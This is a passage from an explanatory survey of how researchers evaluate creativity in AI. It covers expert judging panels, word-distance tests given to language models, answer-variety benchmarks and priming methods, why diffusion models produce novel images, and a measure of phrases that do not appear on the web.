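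### Human verdicts in computing

Computer scientists adopted the idea with little change. In *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity*, Varshney, Pinel and colleagues (2013) describe an IBM program that invents recipes. They borrow the psychologist Keith Sawyer's version of the standard definition, in which a "suitably knowledgeable social group" judges whether a product meets the criteria. They conclude that a creative computer would have no meaning in a universe without people.

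A given dish and regional style could have more than 10²⁴ possible recipes, so IBM's system still needed a way to choose among them. It generates thousands or millions of candidates and ranks them with an automatic assessor. The assessor estimates novelty by comparing a recipe with existing ones, and pleasantness from the chemistry of the ingredients and data about which flavours people like. Varshney and colleagues insist that the assessor "cannot be the final arbiter of creativity", because that decision belongs to people.

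The assessor has more power than this suggests, because people taste only the dishes it has selected. It is also unclear which people make the final judgement. The definition calls for a knowledgeable group, and the paper advises against novice judges, but it also describes a diner who tastes a dish and decides whether it is creative. The poetry results suggest that chefs and diners would sometimes disagree.

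Varshney and colleagues built the assessor partly in response to a complaint that older programs relied on people to select their best work. AARON, a painting program by the artist Harold Cohen, produced 150 pictures a night, and Cohen looked through them all and chose five to print. If a panel of art experts had admired those five, some of the credit would have belonged to Cohen's taste. The same problem arises when someone generates fifty images with a current system and submits the best one.

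Interactive evolution makes human choice part of the generator. Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley and colleagues at the University of Central Florida launched in 2007, shows the visitor a page of pictures, each drawn by a small neural network. The visitor picks the ones they like, without having to define what makes a picture good. The program then draws a new page using slightly altered copies of the networks behind those pictures, sometimes combining two. After many rounds, the visitor can publish a result for other people to develop further. Stanley arrived at a picture of a car by starting from an alien face that another user had bred, without having set out to make a car.

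In 2011 Brian Woolley and Stanley had an automatic search try to recreate pictures that Picbreeder's users had found, rewarding it for each step closer to the target. The search mostly failed, which suggests that people had kept intermediate pictures for reasons other than their resemblance to the final one. But as a test of creativity, Picbreeder lacks most of Amabile's safeguards. Each visitor chooses alone, no one checks whether others would agree, and later visitors see what earlier ones thought worth publishing.

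When researchers use panels to check an automatic metric, they often relax the rules too. In *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning*, Cintas, Das and colleagues (2022) looked for unusual activity inside image generators as a sign of creative output. Ten volunteers judged whether images the method picked out were creative compared with a starting image, and on average they found 78 per cent of them creative. The volunteers worked separately, as Amabile's judges do, but they didn't need to know about art. They saw only the images the method had selected, so the figure doesn't show that the other images would have been rated less creative. For some other images, the study relied on labels from nine people and treated agreement among as few as four as a consensus.

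*Evaluating digital poetry* (2016) stays closer to Amabile's original protocol, applying it to digital poetry for the first time. The judges broadly agreed on the best and worst poems. They also gave some of the reasons for their ratings, although the technique does not require this.

### Can a panel be wrong?

Hennessey and colleagues write that, in this method, agreement among judges is by definition construct validity, meaning that the ratings measure creativity. If suitable judges agree that a product is highly creative, researchers must accept that it is. This makes the method circular, because no evidence could show that judges who agreed were mistaken.

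The poetry study tests this position. Agreement within each group, students and poets, exceeded the 0.70 threshold, but the two groups' verdicts had little in common. Agreement can't show which group was right, so the answer depends on which observers count as "appropriate". Kaufman and colleagues accept this and argue that agreement shows only that the ratings aren't random, not that they are valid. Judges could agree and still have misunderstood the instructions, applied the wrong standards or shared a bias. Kaufman and colleagues instead base the method's validity on the judges' expertise, because they consider experts the final arbiters of what is creative in a field. But this argument is still circular, because it defines creativity as what experts say it is and then concludes that experts are right about it.

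Outside evidence would help to break the circle. Hennessey and colleagues mention that supervisors' ratings of employees correlate with some objective measures of creativity, such as the number of inventions the employees report. This gives only indirect support to a panel that rates collages, because the supervisors were rating people. The technical quality ratings in step 6 also help. In the collage studies, they usually had no significant correlation with the creativity ratings, so the judges were at least not using "creative" to mean "skilful".

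### Who counts as appropriate

Hennessey and colleagues recommend judges who are at least as expert as the makers. Kaufman and Baer add that the most eminent experts may be a poor choice for modest work. Teachers who know what children write may judge a ten-year-old's poem better than a poet laureate would. They also describe "quasi-experts", such as graduate students in a field, who fall between novices and experts and often judge well. In one of their studies, ratings by talented high-school writers correlated with experts' ratings at 0.78 for poems and 0.77 for stories. But *A Scattered CAT* (Cseh and Jeffries, 2019), a critical review of the technique, describes another study in which quasi-experts could stand in for experts in judging writing but not engineering designs.

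More expertise doesn't always bring more agreement. In Maud Hickey's 2001 study of children's musical compositions, described by Kaufman and Baer, music teachers agreed with one another and with music theorists. The three composers disagreed among themselves, so Hickey could not use their ratings, though they may have had the most developed ideas about music of all the judges. A rule that discards panels for disagreeing will tend to favour professions whose members have similar tastes.

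The rule about matching expertise is harder to apply to a machine. A language model can write a haiku, a recipe and a business plan, and it has no level of training comparable with a student's or a professional's. An evaluator could choose judges to suit the genre or the people who will use the output. These two choices may lead to very different panels, as they would for a greeting-card verse.

### Contested work and cost

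*Is Curiosity Killed by the CAT?* objects to the search for consensus itself, using the example of decorated Easter eggs. Artists and craftspeople valued the eggs for their beauty and for the risk of working on something so small and fragile, whereas priests and ethnographers looked for faithfulness to tradition and generally disliked departures from it. A researcher following Amabile's method would probably pick one of these groups or average out their differences.

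Suppose five judges rate one egg 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Both average 3, but nobody feels strongly about the first and the judges disagree sharply about the second. The paper suggests looking at the spread of ratings as well as the average, then studying the contested items separately. This requires no new data. Disagreement isn't necessarily a sign of creativity, because judges may also disagree about something merely confusing. But averages alone can't distinguish a machine that produces bland work from one whose work divides opinion.

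The labor required limits the method more than any of these objections. In the poetry study, ten poets were told to read each of 205 tiny poems twice, which came to about 4,100 readings. A language model could write that many poems in minutes. Cseh and Jeffries found great variation in how researchers handle the workload, including one study in which two judges rated 439 engineering designs. Training non-experts as judges can reduce the work for experts. In a 2005 study, Stephen Dollinger and Michelle Shafran showed five non-artists some drawings along with experts' ratings of them, and the non-artists' ratings of 20 new drawings then correlated with those of artists at about 0.9. Kaufman and Baer doubt that such training would carry over from one art to another, and somebody still has to pay experts to rate the training examples. Evaluators now often use model judges instead.

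### Asking the judges narrower questions

Amabile's judges answer one question, "How creative is this?", and they could disagree for several reasons. A 1996 study of student art, which Kaufman and colleagues cite, asked experts and interested non-experts to rate originality, craftsmanship and quality separately. The two groups' ratings correlated for originality but not for craftsmanship or quality. If this holds more widely, experts and lay judges may mostly agree about how original a work is but disagree about how good it is.

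The computer scientist Graeme Ritchie built this kind of separation into his criteria for judging creative programs, published in their fullest form in 2007. People rate each output for typicality (how good an example it is of its genre) and for quality. The evaluator then calculates proportions from these ratings and compares them with thresholds. Ritchie also uses the "inspiring set", the examples that guided the program's design, as a reference set to identify outputs that merely repeat those examples.

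In an invented example, two programs each write ten riddles. Judges rate each riddle from 0 to 1 for typicality and for quality. The evaluator counts a rating of 0.7 or more as typical or good, and 0.3 or less as untypical or poor. No rating falls in between.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical and good | 6 | 2 |
| Typical and poor | 3 | 1 |
| Untypical and good | 0 | 3 |
| Untypical and poor | 1 | 4 |
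| Share of all riddles that are good | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Share of typical riddles that are good | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Share of all riddles that are untypical and good | 0 | 0.30 |

Program A's riddles are better on average, and the two programs do equally well when they stick to the genre. Only B writes good riddles that depart from it. If four of A's good riddles are also copies from the inspiring set, A has written two good new riddles and B five. An evaluator who wants a dependable supply of riddles for a children's magazine might still choose A, but would find it hard to call A more creative.

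Ritchie's method makes the basis of the verdict explicit, but it still needs human judges, so the questions about who they should be remain. The evaluator must also choose the thresholds and decide which proportions matter. Typicality is hard to rate where no settled genre exists. A riddle can be untypical because it is inventive or because it is broken, so a program deserves credit for untypical work only when the quality rating is also high.

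Anna Jordanous thought that evaluators should first say what they mean by creativity. Her Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems (SPECS), published in 2012, has three steps. The evaluator defines creativity, both in general and for the particular field, turns the definition into standards that can be tested, and tests the system against them. To help with the definition, Jordanous compared the vocabulary of academic papers on creativity with that of papers on other subjects, and derived 14 components of creativity. They include originality and value, but also independence, competence in the field, and social interaction.

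She applied the procedure to programs that improvise music. People who knew about improvisation gave most weight to interaction with other players, musical competence, and intention and emotional involvement, so a highly original program that ignored the other musicians would have done badly. SPECS thus involves experts earlier, so that they help decide what creativity requires as well as who has it. Programmers can also see from the result what to improve, which they can't from Amabile's score. But an evaluator can still pick a definition that suits the system under test, and the procedure only makes that choice visible.

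Simon Colton, who created the painting program The Painting Fool, argued in 2008 that people's beliefs about how a work was made, as well as the work itself, affect whether they see creativity in it. He proposed that software must show skill, appreciation and imagination before people will take it seriously as creative, and compared these to the legs of a tripod because all three are needed. By that standard, AARON showed skill in drawing, but Cohen supplied the appreciation by choosing the pictures.

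An experiment by Beth Hennessey supports the general point about beliefs, though it concerned people, not software. Undergraduates rated collages by children and adults. Some judges were told the makers' real ages, some were given reversed ages, and some were told nothing. Judges who had any age information, true or false, gave higher ratings than those who had none, and the highest ratings went to adults' collages labelled as children's work. Six of the 33 judges said they had taken age into account.

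Colton's argument gives evaluators a reason to show judges the process, whereas Hennessey's result adds to the case for blind evaluation. Information about the maker can change a rating even when it is false, and a language model can write a moving account of how it composed a poem whether or not the account is accurate. *Evaluating digital poetry* reports no known rigorous tests of whether Ritchie's, Jordanous's or Colton's method measures what it is meant to, so none of them yet offers an independent check on an expert panel.

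## Word lists and repeated prompts: creativity scored as distance between answers

Panels are slow and their members disagree, so researchers have looked for tests of creativity that a computer can score. *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (Olson, Nahas and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Divergent Association Task, which takes a few minutes. Participants try to name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, in all their meanings and uses, without using proper names or technical terms. A program then estimates how far apart the words are in meaning, and the average distance is the score.

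### Measuring the distance between words

The program relies on word embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually several hundred, that represents a word. Software derives the numbers from a very large body of text, so that words used in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar numbers. If you think of each list of numbers as an arrow, the cosine of the angle between two arrows shows how alike the words are. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The distance between words a and b is

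100 × (1 − cos(a, b))

and the score is the average distance over all pairs. Only the first seven valid words count, which gives 21 pairs and allows for a few misspellings. With three words there are only three pairs. The cosines in this example are invented.

| Pair | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.80 | 20 |
| cat, thimble | 0.10 | 90 |
| dog, thimble | 0.12 | 88 |

The score is 66. Replacing "dog" with "democracy", which has cosine similarities of 0.05 to "cat" and 0.03 to "thimble", would raise it to 94. Real scores usually fall between 50 and 100.

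Olson and colleagues gave the task to 8,914 people. Scores agreed with established creativity tests at least as well as those tests agreed with each other, according to Medical Xpress' *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021). Olson cautions in the same article that the task measures "only a sliver of one type of creativity".

### Models against 100,000 people

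*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 100,000 people from English-speaking countries who had taken the test online. Each model took it 500 times, in a new conversation each time. GPT-4 scored above the human average, and Google's Gemini Pro scored about level with it. Several of the other models tested, which were released up to June 2025, also beat the average. GPT-4-turbo scored lower than GPT-4, although it was newer.

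No model matched the average of the top half of the human lists, and Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues conclude that fears of AI replacing professional writers are premature. But the comparison is uneven because it leaves out the weaker half of the human lists and keeps all of the models' lists. Dropping the weaker half of GPT-4's lists would have raised its average too. Each person also supplied only one list, so some may have reached the top half partly by luck.

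GPT-4's score also depended on its temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. At the highest temperature it averaged 85.6, better than 72 per cent of the people. Telling it to choose words with varied etymologies raised its score too.

The models' lists were much less varied than the scores suggest. More than 90 per cent of GPT-4-turbo's lists included "ocean". "Microscope" appeared in 70 per cent of GPT-4's lists and "elephant" in 60 per cent, whereas the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent. The formula scores each list separately, so a list gets the same score whether a model writes it once or 500 times.

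### Random words do better

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* compared 15 models with a program that picked ten nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words, and reported that no model scored higher than the random lists at any temperature. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had checked only that models scored higher when given the test's instructions than when asked just for ten words. That showed that the models were following the instructions, but not that a high score required creativity.

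Most models also did better when the prompt named the test and told them to maximise their score. This suggests that they had learned something about the test in training that a person taking it for the first time would not know.

The random program had one unfair advantage because WordNet contains many technical terms, which the rules forbid. The study describes removing proper names, phrases and numerals, but not technical terms. Some embeddings also exaggerate the distance between rare words. To reduce this problem, the study used a newer kind called SBERT instead of GloVe, which the test normally uses. Even so, if random words can win, the score measures only novelty, and only loosely.

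The test can still be useful for people. Someone could also get a high score without being creative by picking nouns at random from a dictionary, but people normally have to search their memories for unrelated words, and those who are good at this tend to do well on other creativity tests. A program can get a high score in other ways, so the link between the score and creativity has to be established again for models.

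The problem extends beyond word lists. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used a similar measure, the average distance between words in a text, to compare haiku by people and by models. The human poems scored higher, but they also strayed further from nature, the traditional subject of haiku. If that explains their higher scores, the poets gained points by departing from the brief.

### Adding a cue

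*Beyond Divergent Creativity* also includes a conditional version of the test, in which all ten nouns must relate to a cue word. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's output included "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". Novelty is scored as before. Relevance is the average of 100 × (1 + cos(cue, word)), so words closer to the cue score higher.

To pass the relevance gate, a model's lists must on average be clearly closer to their cues than random nouns are. Every model passed at every temperature, so the final ranking depended only on novelty.

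The study plots novelty against relevance. Random nouns score high on novelty and low on relevance, and the words a model gives when asked for the closest associations with each cue are at the opposite end. No model scored highest on both measures, so choosing among the models that no other model beats on both means deciding how much relevance to give up for more novelty.

Smaller, faster models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally had higher novelty scores than larger ones, which kept closer to the cue. The study suggests that training larger models to be helpful and safe makes them more predictable, but it did not test this. Another reason for caution is that the ranking favours models that only just meet the relevance requirement, so a stricter requirement would tend to exclude models near the top first. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the small models, had the relevance closest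 to that of random words at low and middle temperatures.

Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the original test, without a cue, to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Larger models scored higher, which seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the gains shrank with size. The two studies may be compatible, because the published coefficients put the top of the fitted curve at roughly 100 billion parameters, with lower scores beyond it. The decline is weak evidence, however, because a curve of this kind has to turn down somewhere and Zhuo and colleagues had to rely on estimates of the size of commercial models.

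### Relevance without a rater

The conditional test scores relevance with the same embeddings it uses for novelty, and nobody read the models' lists to check whether the words fitted the cues. Eleven people wrote their own lists for 70 of the cues, which gave a rough human reference point, but they did not rate the models' lists.

The choice of embeddings can matter as much as the choice of judges. The study ranked the models again using four kinds of embedding. Three of them (GloVe, fastText and SBERT) gave similar rankings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.96. BERT's ranking had no significant correlation with the others. The study's plausible explanation is that BERT's vectors tend to point in a few directions, which makes their cosines less informative. An evaluator who had used only BERT would have reached different conclusions about which models were creative.

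Some evidence suggests that embeddings agree with human judgements. Beaty and Johnson (2021), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, studied a task in which people respond to a noun with a verb. The distance between the two words matched human ratings of novelty and appropriateness almost perfectly, but ratings of creativity only moderately.

One number can track both novelty and appropriateness if the two are nearly opposites. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* describes an earlier study of this task in which random verbs were the most novel and least appropriate, common verbs were the reverse, and creative verbs fell in between. Distance can therefore show where an answer falls between common and random, but a high distance doesn't mean the answer is creative. These results support using embeddings to check whether a word is related to a cue, though one-word replies are an easy case.

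### Variety and novelty

A list of words may be varied, but if nearly every list contains one of them, such as "ocean", that word isn't new. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates variety from novelty. It sorts 17 measures from eight creative tasks into quality (whether an answer does its job), novelty (how far it departs from existing answers) and diversity (how much a model's answers differ from one another). It counts the Divergent Association Task as a measure of diversity, although most studies treat its score as novelty.

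The classification makes sense, because the formula compares the words in a list only with each other. Measuring novelty requires an outside reference set, and Hou and colleagues point out that this set differs by task. A story may be compared with text on the web, a solution to a coding problem with earlier human solutions, and a use for a bottle with its ordinary uses.

In a test of 17 models, those that did well on one measure of quality usually did well on others, and the same was true of measures of diversity. Measures of novelty agreed much less. One measured how much the meaning shifts between neighbouring sentences of a story, and another measured whether a program solves a problem in a new way. Their correlation was −0.25, so a model that did well on one tended to do slightly worse on the other.

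### Sixty-four answers to one prompt

Embeddings can represent whole answers as well as single words, so the distance formula also works for many answers to the same prompt. NoveltyBench, which Yiming Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, takes a related approach with 100 open-ended prompts, including requests for a dad joke and the name of a UFC fighter. A classifier checks whether two answers are essentially the same and sorts a model's answers into groups. The number of groups is the number of distinct answers.

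Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, gave several models each prompt 64 times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each averaged only 2.8 distinct answers, GPT-5.4 averaged 5.5, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, averaged 18.1. A model judge gave all four average quality scores between 89 and 92 out of 100, so quality scores alone would not have shown the difference.

Albalak and colleagues call an answer creative if it is good and differs from a reference set, and a system creative if it reliably gives creative answers that also differ from one another. They measure P-creativity, or what is new to the maker, partly because checking whether an idea is new in history is almost impossible, except for problems such as open mathematical conjectures. Checking what is new to a model requires only a record of its earlier answers. They also argue that the distinction between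 new to the maker and new in history is fading, because models absorb more and more of what people have written.

The first reason is practical and convincing. The second is harder to accept, because a model can be trained on an idea and never mention it. In the experiment, "new to the model" means unlike 64 answers the model gave without the method. When asked for a UFC fighter, Qwen3-8B named Conor McGregor. With the method, it named Royce Gracie, who is also famous. Gracie is a less predictable answer, but it is not new to the model in Boden's sense.

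### Rewarding the hint instead of the answer

The usual way to make a model more creative is to reward it for creative answers. Albalak and colleagues see a paradox in this, because the reward makes the model more likely to repeat an answer, which then stops being novel. Their alternative, creative priming, trains a separate model to write a short hint for each prompt. The original model stays unchanged and answers the prompt with the hint added before it. The hint model is rewarded when the original model's answers are good, novel and varied.

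They compared this with two methods that train the answering model directly. DGRPO rewards answers whose embeddings are far apart, and DARLING uses a classifier to reward answers that differ in meaning. In the version shown here, all three methods also rewarded answers for differing from the untrained model's answers. An answer counted as creative if its quality was above the untrained model's average for that prompt and it was at least 20 points, on the 100-point scale, from the nearest of the 64 reference answers.

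| Qwen3-8B | Average quality | Distinct answers out of 64 | Distinct answers that were also good and novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 90.5 | 18.1 | Not applicable |
| DGRPO | 77.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 |
| Creative priming | 85.7 | 45.3 | 22.8 |

DGRPO produced more distinct answers than DARLING but fewer that were also good and novel, because many of its answers fell below the quality threshold. Creative priming came first on both counts, and it kept its lead when Albalak and colleagues varied the thresholds across their full range.

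This depends on what "good" means. During training, quality was the score from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. For the final test, a large language model marked the answers without any human raters. Its criteria included coherence and completeness, plus a few that another model had written for each prompt.

One of the criteria was surprise, so the quality score already included part of the novelty requirement. DGRPO also shortened answers to an average of about 23 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 261 for the untrained model. A judge that scores completeness may mark these down, but someone who asks for the name of one fighter may be happy with just the name. A human panel could therefore have ranked the methods differently, although nothing here shows that it would have.

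The hints make it unclear how much credit Qwen3-8B deserves for its answers. One prompt asked it to imagine being a time traveller and describe the first thing it noticed. The hint told it to focus on an object that should not exist in that era, and gave a glowing, hand-carved wooden tablet as an example. Qwen3-8B then described a hand-carved obsidian tablet with pulsing strands of metal. The hint-writer seems to have supplied the key idea, like the adult in Boden's example of the girl's metaphor. This is no objection if the creative system consists of both models, but Qwen3-8B on its own deserves less credit.

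Hints written for Qwen3-8B also worked on larger models. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.6's number of distinct answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and its average quality mark rose from 90 to 94. It could evidently produce many more answers than it normally gave, so its usual repetition wasn't simply due to a lack of ideas.

### More ideas, but less variety

A set can also contain many answers that differ little from one another. *What Enables Novel Thoughts?* lists fluency, the number of ideas, among the usual scores for the Alternative Uses Test, along with creativity, novelty and usefulness. Models can produce an almost unlimited number of ideas, so fluency is not a very informative score for them.

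The scoring method can also change whether people or models score higher. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues describe one study of the test in which people did better than GPT-3.5, and another, with a different scoring method, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than people on average.

Researchers at Penn State compared 68 pairs of people with 72 pairs of a person and an AI chatbot. Partners took turns suggesting uses for objects and writing stories. McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, interviewed two of the researchers, Clin Lai and Roger Beaty. The pairs with a chatbot suggested about 12 uses per object, and the human pairs about 10. The AI's ideas were longer, at about 13 words compared with three.

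The AI's answers seemed more original at first, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers accounted for length. Whether they should have done so depends on whether the extra words were padding or turned ordinary ideas into good ones. Older versions of the Torrance tests of creativity gave separate marks for elaboration, though Hou and colleagues note that the current verbal test does not.

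The researchers' main finding was that human pairs produced more varied ideas than people working with a chatbot, and the gap grew as the pairs went on working. This was true even when the researchers looked only at the participants' own ideas, not their partners'. Lai suggests that people working with a chatbot may have been less engaged, but the researchers present this as one interpretation, not a result.

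### One answer or a set

Suppose one model, asked 64 times for a use for a brick, suggests warming a bed with a hot brick every time, and another suggests 64 different uses, all equally good. Someone who asks only once does equally well with either model, but someone who asks for a list needs the second. A teacher whose whole class uses the same model would also prefer the second, because with the first every pupil would hand in the same idea.

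The standard definition applies to single answers, so by that definition the bed warmer is equally creative whichever of the two models suggests it. Variety is a property of a set of answers, and is better seen as evidence about the system. A system that repeats a good idea may have no others, which is also why Pearson and colleagues wanted more than one good painting before calling a machine creative. But variety is evidence of creative ability only if the answers are also good, since the random nouns from WordNet were more varied than anything the models wrote.

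Each of the 100,000 people in the word test wrote one list, whereas GPT-4 wrote 500, with no memory of the others. If one person could take the test 500 times, forgetting it each time, "ocean" might turn up often in their lists too. Comparing the repetition in 500 answers from one model with the repetition in answers from 500 people treats the model as a population. This is reasonable for studying what happens when many people use the same model, but unfair for judging whether the model is as creative as one person.

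Asking for several answers at once is closer to how people take these tests, because the model has access to its earlier answers. Albalak and colleagues asked models for eight answers at a time and instructed them to include unlikely ones. Without any hints, Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave about 24 distinct answers in 64, instead of about three.

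## Image generators and rare phrases: creativity as departure from the training data

Word tests compare a model's answers with one another, or with a sample of other answers to the same prompt. Researchers who study image generators instead compare a model's output with its training data, and call the model creative if it produces things that were not in that data. Chen (2026), in *Towards demystifying the creativity of diffusion models*, a post for Google Research, defines creativity as the ability to generate novel data rather than memorise the training set.

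This usage gives "new to the model" a definite meaning, which "new to the person" lacked in Boden's example of the girl and *Macbeth*, because anyone who has the training set can search it for the closest match to a generated picture. A picture that isn't in the training set may still exist elsewhere, so passing this test does not make it H-creative.

### Why a perfect image generator would only copy

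Many image generators are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to the training images until nothing recognisable remains, and train a neural network to reverse the process. To make a picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it in small steps. At each step, a calculation called the score function gives the direction in which to change the picture.

For any finite training set, the exact score function is known, and a generator that followed it would always reproduce one of the training images. In Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Uncover Hidden Ingredients Behind AI Creativity*, the physicist Giulio Biroli says, "If they worked perfectly, they should just memorize." In practice the networks mostly produce new images, so the novelty must come from errors in the score function they learn. Researchers disagree about which errors matter.

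### Two points on a line

Chen's example uses numbers in place of pictures. The training set contains only −1 and +1. Late in generation, the exact score function pulls every positive number towards +1 and every negative number towards −1, with an abrupt switch at zero, so every run ends on one of the two training points.

Neural networks have trouble learning such an abrupt switch, especially when developers use weight decay, a training technique that favours smoother functions. They learn a gentler version, for which Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, gives a formula. If x is the current number, t the amount of noise left and δ a setting between 0 and 1 (smaller means smoother), the pull on x is

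(1 − x) / t for positive x, with the exact function

δx / ((1 − δ)t) for x between −(1 − δ) and 1 − δ, with the smoothed one.

Outside that middle zone, the two functions are the same. If δ is 0.2, the zone runs from −0.8 to 0.8. At x = 0.4, the exact pull is 0.6/t and the smoothed pull is 0.1/t, which is too weak to move the number all the way to +1. As the noise shrinks, δ shrinks with it, and a number inside the zone ends up at x / (1 − δ), where δ is the starting value.

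| Number late in the process | Final number, exact function | Final number, smoothed function (δ = 0.2 at the start) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −1 | −0.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The smoothed function can produce any number from −1 to 1, and Chen calls filling the gap this way "a simplest form of meaningful creativity". Whether 0.5 is a sensible result depends on what the numbers represent. It is a plausible third person's height if −1 and +1 represent two people's heights, but it may mean nothing if they represent "no" and "yes".

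Pictures raise the same question, because most arrangements of pixels look like static and only a small region of possible images is realistic. Chen argues that smoothing weakens the pull towards particular training images but hardly affects the pull towards that region, so the results can be both new and realistic.

One of Chen's experiments shows where this may fail. When the training points lay on a circle, the networks put new points almost on the straight lines between neighbouring training points, so the results formed a polygon. With four training points, the middle of each side would be only 0.71 of the radius from the centre. With more training points, the polygon comes closer to the circle. Chen calls the setup vastly simplified compared with real image generation.

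### Mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, trace the useful errors to two properties of convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Locality means each pixel's change depends only on a small neighbourhood around it. Equivariance means the network applies the same rule wherever that neighbourhood lies in the picture.

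A network with only equivariance could produce only shifted copies of whole training images. A network with only locality could combine patches from different images, but only in their original positions. A network with both can put any patch anywhere. The finished image is a mosaic in which each pixel matches the centre of the training patch that most resembles its surroundings.

Their simplest example has a training set of two images, one all black and one all white, and neighbourhoods of three pixels by three. The centre of every three-by-three patch in a finished picture must then have the same colour as most of the patch. Vertical stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, because six of the nine pixels in each patch match the centre. Stripes one pixel wide don't, because only three match. A very large number of patterns satisfy the rule, and only two were in the training set.

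Kamb and Ganguli tested the theory by calculating, without training a network, which picture should emerge from a given sample of noise, and comparing it with what trained networks produced from the same noise. For the best-matching network on each of four sets of small images, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The theory also predicted mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the neighbourhoods are only about five pixels wide, so the calculation for one leg does not depend on how many other legs there are.

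Many image generators also use attention, which connects distant parts of a picture. For one network with attention, the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 for a theory in which the network only copies. Kamb and Ganguli observed that this network often seemed to carve a coherent object out of the mosaic, but they don't yet have a full theory of how it does so. Biroli told Quanta Magazine that their work was a very important part of the story but "not the whole story". Language models also produce new combinations, but they rely on neither locality nor equivariance.

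### New faces that look wrong

Breaking an image generator is an easy way to get novel images. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained versions of one network on the same 1,000 photographs of faces and generated images from the same noise with each. The versions differed in their number of pooling layers, which shrink the picture inside the network and so widen the area that influences each pixel. They also differed in their number of channels, which affects how much information the network can carry.

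| Network | Result | New? | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (three pooling layers) | Faces unlike any single training image | Yes | Fairly |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images | Mostly no | Yes |
| Two pooling layers | Highly distorted faces | Yes | No |
| Standard, with fewer channels | Blurred faces | Yes | Less so |

Levine and Weiss define creativity as the ability to generate "highly realistic images" that differ from the training data. Without the realism requirement, the distorted faces would be as creative as the standard ones. Levine and Weiss conclude that a diffusion model succeeds only if its network design suits the kind of data it imitates.

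Levine and Weiss also argue that locality can't be the whole explanation, because networks with the same neighbourhood size gave very different pictures. One of their comparisons, which changed how the network treats the edges of a picture, is weak evidence for this, because Kamb and Ganguli's theory already allows for edges and predicts that they matter. The blurred faces are a harder case for the theory, because changing the number of channels affects neither locality nor equivariance. Levine and Weiss add that their mathematical results cover only simple networks, and that generating high-quality new faces would require a larger training set.

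### Realism without an observer

This usage keeps novelty, replaces value with realism, which is a kind of relevance, and drops surprise and utility. It also drops the observer, because Chen's equations and Kamb and Ganguli's do not include anyone's judgement of whether a picture is interesting, useful or even recognisable. Levine and Weiss describe which faces look realistic, but report no panel of raters.

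Defining value as realism limits what can count as creative, because "realistic" here means resembling the training data. Suppose someone trained a generator only on paintings that won prizes at the Paris Salon. If it produced something like a van Gogh, the picture would count under this theory as a failure to match the data, like the distorted faces, though a field of experts might eventually disagree.

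*Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method for steering a generator towards improbable images. In one experiment, the researchers switched off the part of the method that normally restrains the generator, and people rated the resulting pictures of aliens for creativity from 0 to 5. As the pictures became less probable, ratings rose to about 4 and then fell to 0. The test covered only one subject, but it suggests that observers stop rewarding novelty beyond some point, which a definition of creativity based on absence from the training set doesn't account for.

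The journalist Tom May raises a different objection in Creative Bloq's *Google thinks maths proves its AI is genuinely creative… but is it?*. He accepts Chen's mathematics and calls it a useful corrective to the idea that image generators stitch together stolen fragments, but says that a model finding a point between two training images is "doing geometry, not self-expression". May contrasts this with Monet, who painted Rouen Cathedral about 30 times because he wanted to know how changing light affected it, whereas a diffusion model has no problem to solve and no stake in the result. He adds that showing a model doesn't copy any one image doesn't settle whether companies should have trained it on artists' work without permission or payment.

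May's definition, much like Runco's, concerns the process and the maker, so his objection doesn't contradict the theory. It does show that the word "creative" can mislead readers outside machine learning, who are likely to take it as praise for an artist. May's contrast between artists and models is weaker, since he describes van Gogh's style as partly a mix of Japanese prints and technical experiment. In the Quanta Magazine article, the machine-learning researcher Benjamin Hoover argues that people, too, assemble things from what they have seen and experienced. The difference May identifies is that van Gogh had a reason for the mixture, and neither Chen's equations nor Kamb and Ganguli's deal with reasons.

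### Counting phrases that the web doesn't contain

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) apply the same idea to text in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*. They suspect that language models seem creative largely because the people who wrote their training text were creative. They measure how much of a text could be rebuilt from pieces of the web pages in RedPajama, a collection of about 900 million documents.

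The basic quantity is called L-uniqueness. For a text x, and a minimum length of L words,

uniq(x, L) = (words of x that are in no matching sequence of L or more words) / (all words of x)

where a matching sequence is a run of consecutive words that also occurs in the reference set. The Creativity Index adds up the values of uniq(x, L) over a range of lengths. A stricter version also counts close paraphrases as matches.

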